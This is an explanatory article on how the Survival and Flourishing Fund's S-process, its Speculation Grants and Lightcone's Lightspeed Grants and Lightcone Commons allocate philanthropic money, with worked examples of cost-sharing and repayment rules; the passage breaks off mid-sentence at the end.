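# Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund: what they shared and what followed

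## The two programs and why Lightcone started its own

Lightspeed Grants funded projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, giving priority to reducing the risks from artificial intelligence. Lightcone Infrastructure, a charity in Berkeley, California, ran it for a single round in 2023. The program's main funder was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian engineer and investor who was also giving through an older program, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Lightspeed used SFF's method for dividing money among applicants and drew its fast grants from budgets SFF had already assigned. But it had its own application form, timetable and evaluators, and Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, presented it as a competitor to SFF as well as an offshoot.

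### Tallinn, SFF and SFC

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa, and later an investor director of the AI company DeepMind, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's speaker profile, *Jaan Tallinn*. He also co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on threats to human survival. In the late 2010s he made grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch had co-founded. When BERI stepped back from choosing which organisations should get Tallinn's money, SFF, which Critch had also set up with Tallinn's support, took over some of that work.

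The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, finds a changing group of independent assessors to evaluate them, and passes the resulting recommendations to donors, who make the gifts. SFF mostly works this way, but it also has some money at its disposal. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn, and it keeps a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which the account holder recommends gifts) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

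Grants to companies need another route, and Tallinn's go through the Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a public benefit corporation, meaning a company whose charter commits it to some public purpose besides profit. SFC's job advertisement *Full-Stack Software Engineer* lists Critch as co-owner, Ethan Ashkie as chief executive and Tallinn as the current client. SFC also employs the engineers who maintain SFF's evaluation software, and Ashkie oversees the operations behind SFF's rounds. Roughly, SFF is the name under which SFC's staff run the rounds.

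### Lightcone and Habryka's several jobs

Lightcone is best known for LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. It also runs the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. A week after opening Lightspeed, Lightcone was asking for grants itself, in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* (Habryka, 2023). According to the post, it had run shared offices during 2022 and early 2023, was renovating an old inn in Berkeley as a campus, and had written the app that runs SFF's grant rounds.

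Habryka was involved in nearly every part of the system. He and Critch designed the process and software behind SFF's fast grants, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), which also lists him as a Speculator, one of the people with a personal budget for approving those grants. In 2023 he said he had spent more than five years on grantmaking for SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers decide where its donations go. He also led Lightcone, which has received money through SFF. In the 2026 round, SFF recommended more than $3 million for it.

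Accounts of who built SFF's software differ slightly in emphasis. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation published by Chen, Habryka said he had "historically built the S-process" (SFF's name for its method) while collaborating a lot with SFF. SFF's biography of Critch credits him with co-developing the method. *Job openings SWE PM and grants coordinator to help improve*, from Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), describes the software as developed by SFC. These claims are compatible if several people designed the method, Lightcone wrote the app and SFC later hired engineers to extend it. Habryka has elsewhere shared the credit with SFC, Critch and others in this way. Lightcone already knew the tool from working on it, so it didn't have to invent a method for Lightspeed or learn someone else's.

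### What Lightspeed took from SFF

In the S-process, several evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, assess the applications, and each tells the software how much they value every further dollar to each applicant. The funder decides how much weight each evaluator gets, and the software then computes how much each applicant would receive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the "S" stands for "simulation" because the software can rerun the calculation with a larger budget or different evaluators.

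Unlike the members of an ordinary grant committee, the evaluators never have to agree. An evaluator who thinks highly of an unusual project can direct money to it while the others put theirs elsewhere. The funder also decides last, which Habryka considers very valuable. He told Chen that a funder can read the evaluators' reasoning and see which grants an extra million dollars would fund before deciding whether to give more than planned, give less, or pull out.

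A round of this kind takes months. For applicants who can't wait, SFF has Speculation Grants, which a single Speculator can approve before the round's decisions are made. SFF started the program with about 20 Speculators, who had about $4 million between them, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was among the first to get a budget. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) told readers of his blog that Tallinn was in effect giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit, and he invited pitches as short as a paragraph. He was advising SFF and never held the money, and any charity he chose still had to file a formal application.

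Lightspeed offered the same thing, which it called venture grants. Lightcone had no grantors of its own for 2023, so it let SFF's Speculators spend their existing budgets on Lightspeed's applicants.

### The launch, June 2023

Habryka opened the round on 7 June with *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023). Lightcone had a budget of $5 million, about half of what SFF's round in the second half of 2022 had distributed. Applicants could ask for anything from $5,000 to $5 million. They had thirty days to apply, and Habryka estimated the form would take one or two hours. Lightcone would reply within 60 days, around the start of August. Anyone with an urgent need could tick a box for venture grants, briefly explain the urgency, and hear back within 14 days.

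Lightspeed accepted applications from individuals and from projects without a charity. Where necessary, Hack Club Bank would act as fiscal sponsor, meaning an existing charity receives the grant on the project's behalf. Under SFF's narrower rules, Aaronson could consider only registered charities in the United States or Britain when he invited pitches in 2022, so he had to rule out individuals and political advocacy groups.

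About five evaluators would judge the applications. Lightcone and its funders chose them for their general reasoning ability and for how many of the applicants and their referees they were likely to know. Besides AI risk, Habryka named three areas of interest: preventing new biological pathogens, improving the reasoning of important decision-makers, and finding considerations that could change how people think about the future. He also listed some past grants of the sort he hoped to make, ranging from $13,000 for a group developing self-administered COVID vaccines to $524,000 for the Fund for Alignment Research. All of them had come from SFF or the Long-Term Future Fund, so Habryka had no major objection to what the existing funders supported, only to how they operated.

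Habryka thought that application forms were needlessly complicated and that existing grantmakers were too slow, since they could take months to answer, often without any word in between. He believed the waiting was more than an inconvenience, because an organisation plans differently when it doesn't know whether it will have money next quarter. For a small project, the wait can be longer than the work itself. Someone might run a successful trial, then wait months for funding for the next step. He eventually wanted to answer most applicants within two weeks. The 60-day limit was a compromise for the first round, while Lightcone was getting started.

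Donors added to the delay by playing what Habryka called "donor-chicken". When two donors like the same organisation and each would be content for the other to fund it, both hold back to see what the other does, and the organisation has to wait. He also thought donors had poor options. They could fund friends and acquaintances, start a foundation, or give to something like the Long-Term Future Fund, where they would see little of the reasoning behind grants, and less than before because it was publishing fewer write-ups. At Lightspeed, they could read the applications themselves and either rely on the evaluators or bring their own. Habryka expected demand for this to grow because a recent rise in interest in the dangers of AI would bring in people looking for somewhere to give.

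Of these reasons, slow answers and burdensome forms make the better case for a separate program, because a new organiser can change the form and timetable while keeping the same underlying method. Donor-chicken is instead a reason to bring more donors into the S-process, which splits the cost when several parties want to fund the same organisation, and SFF was already running one. That argument was also weaker in a round that depended mainly on Tallinn.

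The burden of SFF's own application form in 2023 is harder to establish. Habryka's announcement criticised grantmakers in general without singling out SFF. Aaronson, who wanted charities to apply, had assured them in 2022 that the form "isn't too bad". In 2026, Chen, who had just been through an SFF application, called it the most complicated he had ever seen, and Habryka said he had been trying to fix it for years without success. These accounts come from an applicant and from someone about to launch an alternative, but "for years" suggests that the form was already causing frustration around the time of Lightspeed.

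Readers generally welcomed the announcement, though some doubted its promises. One pointed out that individual applicants had to budget for their taxes, which few people can work out in an hour or two. Habryka told them to apply anyway and conceded that it might take longer. Another asked why anyone should believe the dates, given how often funders in the field had missed theirs. Habryka called the criticism fair but was confident about August, because the evaluation process more or less fixed that date. He also expected to answer venture applicants within 14 days, but was unsure whether that would mean rejecting a lot of them.

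### A "kind of spinoff"

Ian David Moss wrote that he was "super confused" about how Lightspeed related to SFF. Tallinn was the primary funder of both. The method sounded to Moss like the S-process, with about five evaluators using an app Lightcone had developed, and the venture grants seemed to come out of SFF Speculators' balances. As far as he could tell, the main difference was the faster turnaround. He asked whether there were other differences, and whether an organisation applying to SFF should also apply to Lightspeed.

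Habryka largely accepted the description. He replied that Lightspeed was "a kind of spinoff of the SFF" and also a way to create more competition between mechanisms for distributing the money of Tallinn and other funders. He said the two had a lot in common behind the scenes for the time being, though he thought applicants would already notice a difference, and he had made many changes to the app and the evaluation process that they would not see. None of Lightspeed's evaluators had served in SFF's last round or would serve in its next, he said, so applying to both made a pretty large difference to an applicant's chances.

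Although the two programs shared a main funder, Tallinn, they could still compete for his confidence and that of any donor who joined later. If one round produced better grants or treated applicants better, he could give more of his money through that program. In 2023, both used much the same rule for dividing money, so comparing them would have revealed little about the rule. It would mostly have been a test of their evaluators and how they handled applicants.

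Habryka expected the programs to diverge, because Lightcone would control its whole product in later rounds and could change more of it. Lightcone had borrowed SFF's venture grantors to start sooner and planned to recruit its own for the next round. Lightspeed never held that round, so its only version was the 2023 one, which added a new application form and new evaluators to SFF's existing system.

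### Chronology

- 2019: SFF starts with BERI's grant and holds its first round in the last quarter of the year, distributing $2.01 million. From 2020 through 2023 it runs two rounds a year, as Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* record.
- January 2022: Aaronson announces his budget under SFF's new Speculation Grants program.
- June 2023: Lightcone opens Lightspeed Grants on the 7th, with applications due by 6 July.
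- July 2026: Lightcone launches Lightcone Commons, a platform on which many donors can read applications, follow evaluators they trust and split the cost of grants, with a round planned every three months.

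## How evaluators' judgments become grant amounts

Grants stay provisional until late in an S-process round. Evaluators and funders can both revise their entries, and the software recalculates the amounts after each change.

### Putting a value on the next dollar

For each applicant, an evaluator draws a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. It normally slopes downward, since an organisation's first $50,000 might pay its only researcher and its tenth $50,000 might pay for a nicer office. In SFF's 2021 round, evaluators shaped the curve with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the line between those points bent. The line was straight by default.

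Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar to project P at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000. The first dollar to project Q is worth 6, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at $300,000. The software spends the evaluator's budget a little at a time, always where the next dollar is worth most. P gets the first $40,000, at which point its next dollar is also worth 6. After that, both projects get money at rates that keep the values of their next dollars equal. A budget of $100,000 gives each project $50,000, and a budget of $220,000 gives P $70,000 and Q $150,000.

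An evaluator's values matter only relative to one another. If the evaluator doubled every value, each project would get the same amount, so a generous evaluator has no more influence than a harsh one. Grant amounts also depend heavily on how much money a project can absorb. Q began as the less valuable project, but with the larger budget it gets more than twice as much as P.

That gives applicants a reason to ask for a lot, and it can tempt evaluators to exaggerate. An evaluator who thinks an organisation could use at most $200,000 should end its curve there. But the last few thousand dollars would then have almost no value on the curve, so that money would probably go to other projects. Ending the curve at $400,000 would make the organisation more likely to get the full $200,000, but it would overstate what the organisation needs.

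Habryka gave Chen a simpler version in which each evaluator lists where they would spend the first $10,000, then the next amount, and so on. The list has to run well past what the evaluator expects to direct, because nobody knows their budget in advance, and when other evaluators share the cost of a grant, the money saved goes to projects further down.

Funders do much the same with the evaluators. A funder might trust Alice most, but think that after her first million dollars her remaining choices are no better than Bob's first ones, and so start giving money to both. In 2021, the evaluator who directed the most SFF money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least. Evaluators could also assign money to "hold", a pretend applicant that meant saving the money for a later round.

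The software can calculate grants from unfinished curves, so evaluators can see provisional amounts while they still have time to debate them. In the funding round for the second half of 2023, evaluators discussed their assessments and updated the simulation until the end of their last meeting (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They chose topics by approval voting, in which everyone backs as many options as they like. In 2021, the software helped by highlighting disagreements, and as the deadline approached, evaluators focused on opinions that could still change the grants.

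Funders can then make final adjustments, and they also decide the size of the round, so the result can differ greatly from the plan. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), SFF had expected to distribute $10–20 million that year but recommended $34.33 million. The three evaluators on its Freedom Track, a panel concerned with protecting liberty as AI spreads, directed $13.99 million of this, compared with SFF's estimate of $2–4 million.

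### Why one enthusiast is enough

SFF acknowledges that the process favours projects at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them would be content to fund. Suppose six evaluators each have enough money for their ten favourite projects. A project that all six rank eleventh gets nothing, while one that a single evaluator ranks first gets funded even if the other five would never have considered it. A committee deciding by majority vote would tend to do the opposite.

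Since 2024, SFF has partly offset this with a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves are an average of everyone else's. To build it, SFF has to put the evaluators on a common scale, and it weights them to have equal influence. In 2025, SFF recommended $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Of that, $1.561 million came from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated evaluator. FAR AI, another AI safety group, had modest support from all three tracks, and the simulated evaluator supplied $676,000 of its $919,000. The simulated evaluator directed only about a tenth of the round's money, and a slightly smaller share in 2024, so most of the money still depended on an individual evaluator being keen on a group.

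The same feature makes it easy for some evaluators to fund a project that others think is harmful. If a curve can't go below zero, an evaluator who considers a project dangerous has no more effect on its grant than one who considers it useless. Evaluators who object can try to change the supporters' minds or publicly disown the grant, which SFF then marks with an asterisk. In 2025, a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a company, had two asterisks.

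Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served as an SFF evaluator four times, suggested after his first round in 2021 that evaluators should be able to enter negative values that everyone could see. Deciding how the software should use those values is harder. If one evaluator could veto another's grant with a negative value, the process would lose much of its appeal for unusual projects.

### Sharing the cost

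Two evaluators will often want to fund the same project, and the software has to decide whose money pays for it. When Lightspeed opened in 2023, Habryka published the rule it would use:

1. Each evaluator spends their whole budget as if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators have funded the same dollars of a project's budget, each gets part of the money back. If four evaluators each give an organisation $1,000, it keeps $1,000 and each of them gets back $750.
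3. Each evaluator spends the refund on whatever comes next on their own list, again ignoring the others.
4. The software repeats this until the refunds shrink to almost nothing.

Suppose evaluators A and B have $100,000 each. A wants to fund project X up to $60,000, then Y up to $60,000, then Z. B wants to fund X up to $60,000, then W up to $80,000. Both first give X $60,000, then A gives the remaining $40,000 to Y and B gives the remaining $40,000 to W. Together they have given X $60,000 too much, so each gets back $30,000. A gives $20,000 of this to Y, bringing it to $60,000, and $10,000 to Z. B gives all $30,000 to W, and no project is now overfunded.

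| Project | A alone | B alone | Total without coordination | Total after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Y | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Z | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| W | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |

Without coordination, X would have received twice what either evaluator thought it should get. The refunds move the extra $60,000 to projects further down the evaluators' lists.

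In SFF's 2023 description, the evaluators instead take turns, each giving a little money to whichever project they currently value most. In 2021, each turn was worth $1,000. In the example, A and B would both spend their first 30 turns on X, bringing it to its $60,000. The final grants would match those in the table.

The two rules can divide costs differently, however, because turn-taking can make the evaluator who is keener on a project pay more for it. Suppose B wanted to give W $40,000 first, then fund X up to $60,000, and then fund a new project, V. Under the refund rule, B still pays half the cost of X, because B would have funded all of it if acting alone. Under turn-taking, A has already put $40,000 into X by the time B gets there. They split the remaining $20,000, so A pays $50,000 and B pays $10,000. This leaves A with $20,000 less for other projects than under the refund rule,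 and B with $20,000 more for V.

The material the two programs published doesn't make clear whether Lightspeed's software worked differently from SFF's. Habryka wrote that Lightspeed had settled on its rule after trying many variations, which suggests that the wording was deliberate. But Lightcone had also helped build SFF's software, and SFF's short description could be a loose account of similar code.

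Lightcone Commons, the 2026 successor, has a different rule for shared costs. Funders split them in proportion to how much each is giving in that round, and evaluators split them in proportion to the budgets they direct. If A had $200,000 and B had $100,000, A would pay $40,000 of X's $60,000 and B would pay $20,000, so each would spend a fifth of their budget on it. With equal shares, each would pay $30,000, so the proportional rule leaves B $10,000 more for W and A $10,000 less for Z. The split covers only the part of a grant that both want to make. If one funder would give a project $100,000 and another would give it $150,000, the second pays the last $50,000 alone.

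Lightcone calls this rule imperfect but "good enough". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes the platform's participants as taking turns. In simple cases, taking turns would give the same result if the size of a turn depended on the budget, but Lightcone's explanation doesn't mention turns.

### Leaving the bill to someone else

Under all these rules, an evaluator can gain by hiding a preference. In the first example, B could leave X off the list, knowing that A will fund it. X would still get $60,000, all of it from A. B could then give W the full $80,000 and have $20,000 left for something else, while Y would drop back to $40,000 and Z would get nothing. If A did the same, nobody would fund X, even though it was the first choice of both, and the process would have produced the donor-chicken it was supposed to prevent.

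Habryka told Chen that funders should take some responsibility for checking whether anyone is gaming the system. Funders decide last, so they can give less money to an evaluator who is. Mowshowitz thinks the gaming would be obvious, which would defeat its purpose. He also credits SFF with an unusually strong culture of playing fair and shutting out those who don't.

The check works best when funders have a good idea of what an evaluator should like. If an evaluator has praised a project for months and then leaves it out, the omission looks suspicious. Omissions are harder to judge on Commons, where evaluators may skip projects outside their field. An evaluator could have left a project out so that others would fund it, thought little of it, or never opened the application. However, Commons shows everyone's spending order to all funders and evaluators by default, so rivals who pay more than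 their share can notice and complain.

Giving funders the final say puts another pressure on evaluators. An evaluator in SFF's 2026 round, whom readers address as Zach, argued in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* that evaluators will tell funders what they want to hear and recommend grants that will please them. Foundation staff do this too, but Zach expected it to be worse when evaluators openly compete for money. Habryka replied that competition also leads evaluators with different worldviews to criticize each other's work, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation and have reason to present a united front.

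Habryka's point is convincing about bad reasoning, which rival evaluators have a strong incentive to expose, but less so about flattery, because the rivals want the same funder's approval. Flattery should be less of a problem on a platform with several funders who disagree, since an evaluator can lose favour with one and still direct money for another. Tallinn was the only funder in SFF's 2024 and 2025 rounds.

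### Too many applications

The method also depends on evaluators having enough time to form informed opinions before putting them into a curve. Zach complains at length in *SFF is very suboptimal* that they didn't have enough in 2026. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but Zach found that the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. One task was to spend an hour looking at the top of each of some 150–200 applications and scoring it from 0 to 4 for interest, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. Evaluators also had to enter assessments of at least 50 applications. Zach doesn't remember reading any application in full, and says evaluators often relied on AI summaries.

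The budget arrangement made it harder to stop at 30 hours. Funders decide at the end of the round how much money each evaluator will direct, and Zach thought that evaluators who put in more time tended to get more.

Mowshowitz agreed with Zach's specific criticisms but was more positive about SFF overall. He often spent more than the 30 hours, sometimes several times more. The 2026 round had over 200 applications even after SFF filtered out those without an initial endorsement, and he thought the process was "clearly breaking down" because nobody could keep so many in their head. A newcomer would presumably have found it harder, since Mowshowitz already knew the system and many of the applicants.

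Evaluators' haste and inexperience can directly affect the grants, because the software uses their curves exactly as entered. Zach described a capable evaluator whose curves at first implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. The evaluator changed some of them after Zach objected. Someone who thought they might be that evaluator replied that the figure had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the post.

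Matching pledges, which SFF introduced in 2025, added another possible source of error. Tallinn promises to match outside donations to an applicant up to a limit, and the software raises the applicant's evaluation to reflect the outside money. Zach said SFF explained the details only at the very end of the 2026 process, and he expected that several evaluators had left the settings at their defaults. For Commons, Habryka planned to drop the special calculation and let evaluators weigh a match like any other evidence.

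Someone from SFF's side disputed parts of this account in the comments on Zach's post, saying that evaluators had divided the applications among themselves for closer investigation and had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200. There had been about 120 applications the year before, so evaluators had about 80 more to skim, but the required work was otherwise the same. This answers the charge that everyone had to evaluate everything, but not the complaint about time, because 50 assessments in 30 hours would leave 36 minutes for each, with no time for meetings or skimming the rest.

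Habryka had made a similar charge to Chen, saying that SFF wanted every evaluator to read every application, which he called "insane". When he repeated a version of it at the launch of Commons, he got a similar correction, that SFF requires evaluators to skim all the applications or otherwise familiarise themselves with them, but not to evaluate them all. Habryka replied that he had meant the skimming, as well as SFF's practice, at least in the past, of assigning every application to someone for investigation. He then changed his wording.

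SFF's wording may have contributed to the confusion. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* told applicants that all three tracks of the main round would evaluate every application guaranteed a place. Two of those tracks had three evaluators each. If each evaluator assessed the minimum of 50, a track would cover at most 150 of the roughly 200 applications, so it could evaluate them all only if a skim counted as an evaluation.

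There is a reasonable case for having every evaluator skim every application when one enthusiast is enough to get a project funded, because each extra reader might be that enthusiast. The case weakens as the number of applications grows and evaluators spend less time on each, since they are unlikely to develop much enthusiasm for a project in 18 seconds.

Commons has a screening team read and tag each application, then lets evaluators choose which ones to look at. Mowshowitz intended to skip applications outside his main interests by default. This should give him more time for the applications he understands, but a project that fits nobody's specialty may be read only by the screeners.

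## Fast grants made before the round decides

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has run its main round only once a year since 2024. Each round takes six to eight months from announcement to recommendations, according to its March 2026 FAQ. A group that missed the April 2026 deadline has to wait for the next round, and will get an answer in September 2027 if SFF keeps to the same calendar. Speculation Grants give such a group a chance of getting money in the meantime.

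### An advance on the round's money

A Speculator can approve a grant alone, although SFF expects them to tell the other Speculators. SFF sets no deadline for a decision. Applicants can get an answer within a week, but most hear within a few weeks to a month. Charities usually get the money about 20 business days later, though checks by the donor-advised fund can add one to three months. Background checks on companies also take one to three months. The whole process, from request to payment, often takes a month or two, and sometimes longer.

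The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that "to get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less," because the grant has to be judged afterwards in the next round.

The grant is an advance on whatever that round recommends. If a Speculator approves $Y and the round later recommends a total of $Z, the applicant gets a further

max(0, Z − Y),

which is the difference between the two, or nothing if the difference is negative. A charity with a $50,000 Speculation Grant and a $120,000 recommendation gets another $70,000, so it ends up with the $120,000 the evaluators chose. If the round recommends only $30,000, the charity gets nothing more but keeps its $50,000. It can't lose money by accepting the advance, though SFF warns that a poor evaluation can damage its reputation and the Speculator's.

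The program began with $4 million. While SFF was still running two rounds a year, it reported about $10 million spread over some 20 Speculators. By February 2025 it had about $20 million and 40 Speculators, the latest totals it seems to have published. The growth to $10 million came mostly from larger budgets, and the growth to $20 million from adding Speculators, since the average budget stayed at about $500,000. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators. Some stay anonymous, but the public list includes Critch, Habryka, Mowshowitz and the philosopher Seth Lazar.

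### Betting on the evaluators

A Speculator's budget is an entry in SFF's spreadsheet. Whenever a Speculator spends some of it, SFF records an "impact future", which later raises or lowers the budget depending on the grant's evaluation in the next round.

In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, leaving her with $150,000. At the end of the round, SFF uses the evaluators' marginal value functions to work out how much good they think that $50,000 did. It measures this in "first dollars", where the most valuable dollar Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1 and every other dollar counts as some fraction of that. Beta's $50,000 comes to $33,000 in first dollars, so on average each dollar was about two-thirds as valuable as the best one in the round. If Alice is also an evaluator, SFF leaves her values out of the calculation.

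Tallinn then chooses a total amount to put back into the Speculators' budgets. SFF divides it by the combined first-dollar value of all the Speculation Grants to get a multiplier. Here the multiplier is 3, so Alice gets back $99,000 and her new budget is

$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

With a multiplier of 3, Alice breaks even if the evaluators value her grant at just under $17,000, a third of what the best dollars in the round would have been worth. But the multiplier falls when the other Speculators choose better grants. Suppose Tallinn puts in $3 million and all the Speculation Grants together are worth $1 million in first dollars, which gives the multiplier of 3. If better choices by the others had raised that total to $1.5 million, the multiplier would have been 2, and Alice would have got back $66,000 for the same grant and finished with $216,000.

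This arrangement rewards Speculators for predicting the round's judgment. SFF itself says that Speculators who want bigger budgets should fund what the next round will value highly, though they're free to spend on other things. It's a sensible way for Tallinn to find people whose taste matches that of evaluators he trusts, without assessing each grant himself. SFF also brings in new evaluators every year, which makes it harder for Speculators to learn one panel's preferences and cater to them.

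It isn't a very good way to reward speed, which is supposed to be its purpose. Unless the evaluators take timing into account, Alice gets her $99,000 whether the Beta Institute would have closed without the early money or had enough in the bank to run for a year. She also loses budget if she is right about a project and the panel is wrong.

A commenter on SFF's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the program raised a more worrying case, in which a project will probably do serious harm but has a one-in-ten chance of looking far better than everything else by the next round. If values can't go below zero, a Speculator who funds that project can lose only the amount of the grant and could win most of the pot.

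A made-up example illustrates this. Suppose the project gets $50,000, other Speculation Grants total $1 million, and the project turns out to be worth a hundred times as much per dollar as the rest. It then counts for $50,000 in first dollars, and the others together count for $10,000. If Tallinn puts $1.05 million back into the budgets, the Speculator who funded the project gets five-sixths of it, or $875,000. A one-in-ten chance of that is worth $87,500 on average, for a $50,000 grant.

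Tallinn could undermine the bet by choosing a smaller total, and SFF says it may change the settlement rules if it notices problems. The numbers are also extreme. Still, 40 people can each approve grants alone, so a harmful project can get funded if just one of them is optimistic about it, and under the formula a disastrous grant counts no worse than a wasted one.

### Lightspeed's 14 days

Lightspeed's venture grants came out of these same budgets, and Lightspeed's round was then supposed to raise or lower each Speculator's budget according to the value its panel thought that Speculator's grants had produced. Speculators therefore had to predict the judgments of a second panel.

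Lightcone asked applicants to tick the box for a 14-day answer only if it would really help them, because money for venture grants was limited. But in the comments, Habryka recommended ticking it to anyone who wasn't sure they would go ahead with a project, or who was applying for several at once. More than 200 people ticked it.

Habryka later wrote that Lightcone "did get back to everyone within 2 weeks" about the fast grants. An email that one applicant posted makes this hard to accept as stated. On 29 July, Lightcone wrote to the more than 200 people who had asked to be considered for both a venture grant and the main round, saying that the time for venture grants was over and that any grant would now come from the main round. At two weeks per application, people who applied on the last day, 6 July, should have had an answer by 20 July, and those who applied in the first week should have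 had one in June.

Lightcone may have already answered these people individually and sent the email as a reminder, but it reads more like their first definite news that they wouldn't get a fast grant. The email was also written at the time, whereas Habryka was writing from memory. Perhaps the successful applicants heard quickly while many of the others were left waiting, even though a prompt rejection is almost as useful as a prompt acceptance to someone deciding whether to take another job.

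Lightcone did better with the main round. In its July email, it gave 14 August as the likely date for decisions and promised money by the end of the month. According to its records, it wrote on 8 August, about two months after the launch, to the applicant who had posted the email, but the message bounced. He found out months later, when he asked in the comments what had happened. Habryka recalled that decisions went out at the deadline or perhaps a week or two after it, and that Lightcone later reversed some rejections because it had received more money.

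JJ Hepburn, who followed the round as an observer, remembered decisions taking "much longer than expected" but still being "pretty quick overall", which seems about right. He also thought it was a mistake to name a program after speed when everyone else was failing at it, and odd to base a fast program on the S-process, which he had never known anyone to run quickly. Habryka replied that this overlooked the fast grants, which were by far the quickest way of deciding on grants that he knew of. At the launch, one of Habryka's colleagues had suggested the name "Quite Fast Grants" instead, saying that "lightspeed" ought to mean about 24 hours.

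### The way into the round

In 2024, SFF also began using Speculation Grants to determine who was eligible for its S-Process round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) required applicants, for the first time, to request a Speculation Grant, and normally to receive one too. Speculators had about two weeks after the application deadline to approve grants that would count for that round. A later grant would move the applicant to the following round.

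From the start, evaluators could make an exception and assess applications that had no Speculation Grant, which SFF now calls whitelisting. In its announcement for 2026, SFF describes this as rare and says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. The figure doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting a Speculation Grant, because it leaves out everyone who asked for one and never reached the evaluators.

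Habryka described the grant as a requirement when he launched Lightcone Commons. After someone from SFF's side pointed out the exception, he softened his wording, thinking the exception was new, though SFF's 2024 announcement had already allowed it. He added that he still wouldn't feel comfortable telling anyone that the grant was optional "in any meaningful way". That is the right advice for applicants, because they can't count on an evaluator finding and whitelisting their application.

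The rule gives evaluators a shorter list to work through, but it isn't a strict filter, because any one of about 40 people can let an applicant in. It also makes one grant serve as both fast funding and a way into the round. A group with plenty of money may deserve a large grant in the autumn and not need a small one in May, but it has to get the small one to be sure that evaluators will consider it.

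Habryka complained to Chen that applicants have to explain why they need money quickly even when they don't. He also complained about having to give answers in three forms, as applicants did in the 2024 round. By February 2025, SFF had made the request for a Speculation Grant part of its main application, which should have removed at least some of the duplication.

SFF told Speculators that they didn't need to change much about how they chose grants. But their approval now gets a project considered by the evaluators as well as funded, so a Speculator who finds a project interesting but isn't convinced has a reason to approve a small sum and let the evaluators decide. In 2026, Speculators could also send an application to one of SFF's three new theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, if they thought it had a better chance there, even if the applicant hadn't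 asked for this.

### The dispute over advocacy groups

Once a Speculation Grant is the normal way into a round, refusing one to a whole class of organisations can harm them much more than a few months' delay would. Habryka told Chen in 2026 that SFF had blocked all such grants to advocacy organisations. By his account, about 25 groups had more or less been told to expect the money when SFF changed its mind. He guessed that the grants totalled $5–6 million, then gave a range of $3–10 million, and he knew of one worth $500,000. If Speculators still had about $20 million in total, his middle guess would be more than a quarter of it.

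These are one critic's rough estimates from an AI-edited transcript, which Chen warns sometimes distorts what the speakers meant. Habryka also described the grants as delayed, so the groups may still have had a chance in the main round.

SFF doesn't seem to have given its side in public. Its March 2026 FAQ limits recommendations by country and legal status and has no rule against advocacy groups, but it may predate the dispute. In its announcement for 2026, SFF invited applications for policy advocacy on climate change and legislative advocacy for animals. Like all applicants, these groups needed a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration. That is hard to reconcile with a complete ban, so either SFF changed course after inviting them or the ban was narrower than Habryka made it sound.

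SFF has always described Speculators' choices as non-binding suggestions, so it was probably within its own rules. Habryka objected that the groups had been relying on these grants because the round is so slow, and that Speculators are there to spare them the wait. If his account of events is right, the objection is strong, because an organisation can't plan around a fast grant that SFF may stop after a Speculator has said yes. He told Chen that this finally pushed him into building an alternative.

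### Direct grants on Lightcone Commons

Commons has fast grants too, but applicants can enter a round without one. Each funder can give budgets to people they trust, called direct grantors. The funder can review every grant these people make, have Lightcone's staff run through a short checklist, or let the money go out at once. Other funders can't block a grant. Lightcone can refuse to send one through its own charity or company, but the funder can then pay the project directly.

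Applicants should also depend on fast grants less than they do at SFF, because Lightcone Commons runs quarterly rounds. A project that just misses a deadline should hear back in about five months, compared with about 17 at SFF. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but he wants most successful applicants to eventually get at least part of their money within one or two weeks. By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round's grants, and its *Apply* page still listed direct grantors among the people who can read applications.

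Commons has a simpler repayment rule than SFF. The first dollars that the next round allocates to a project go back into the direct grantor's budget, up to the size of the original grant. If a grantor with $200,000 gives the Beta Institute $50,000 and the round then allocates it $120,000, the grantor gets $50,000 back and Beta gets the other $70,000. Beta does exactly as well as it would at SFF, but the person who took the risk on it may not:

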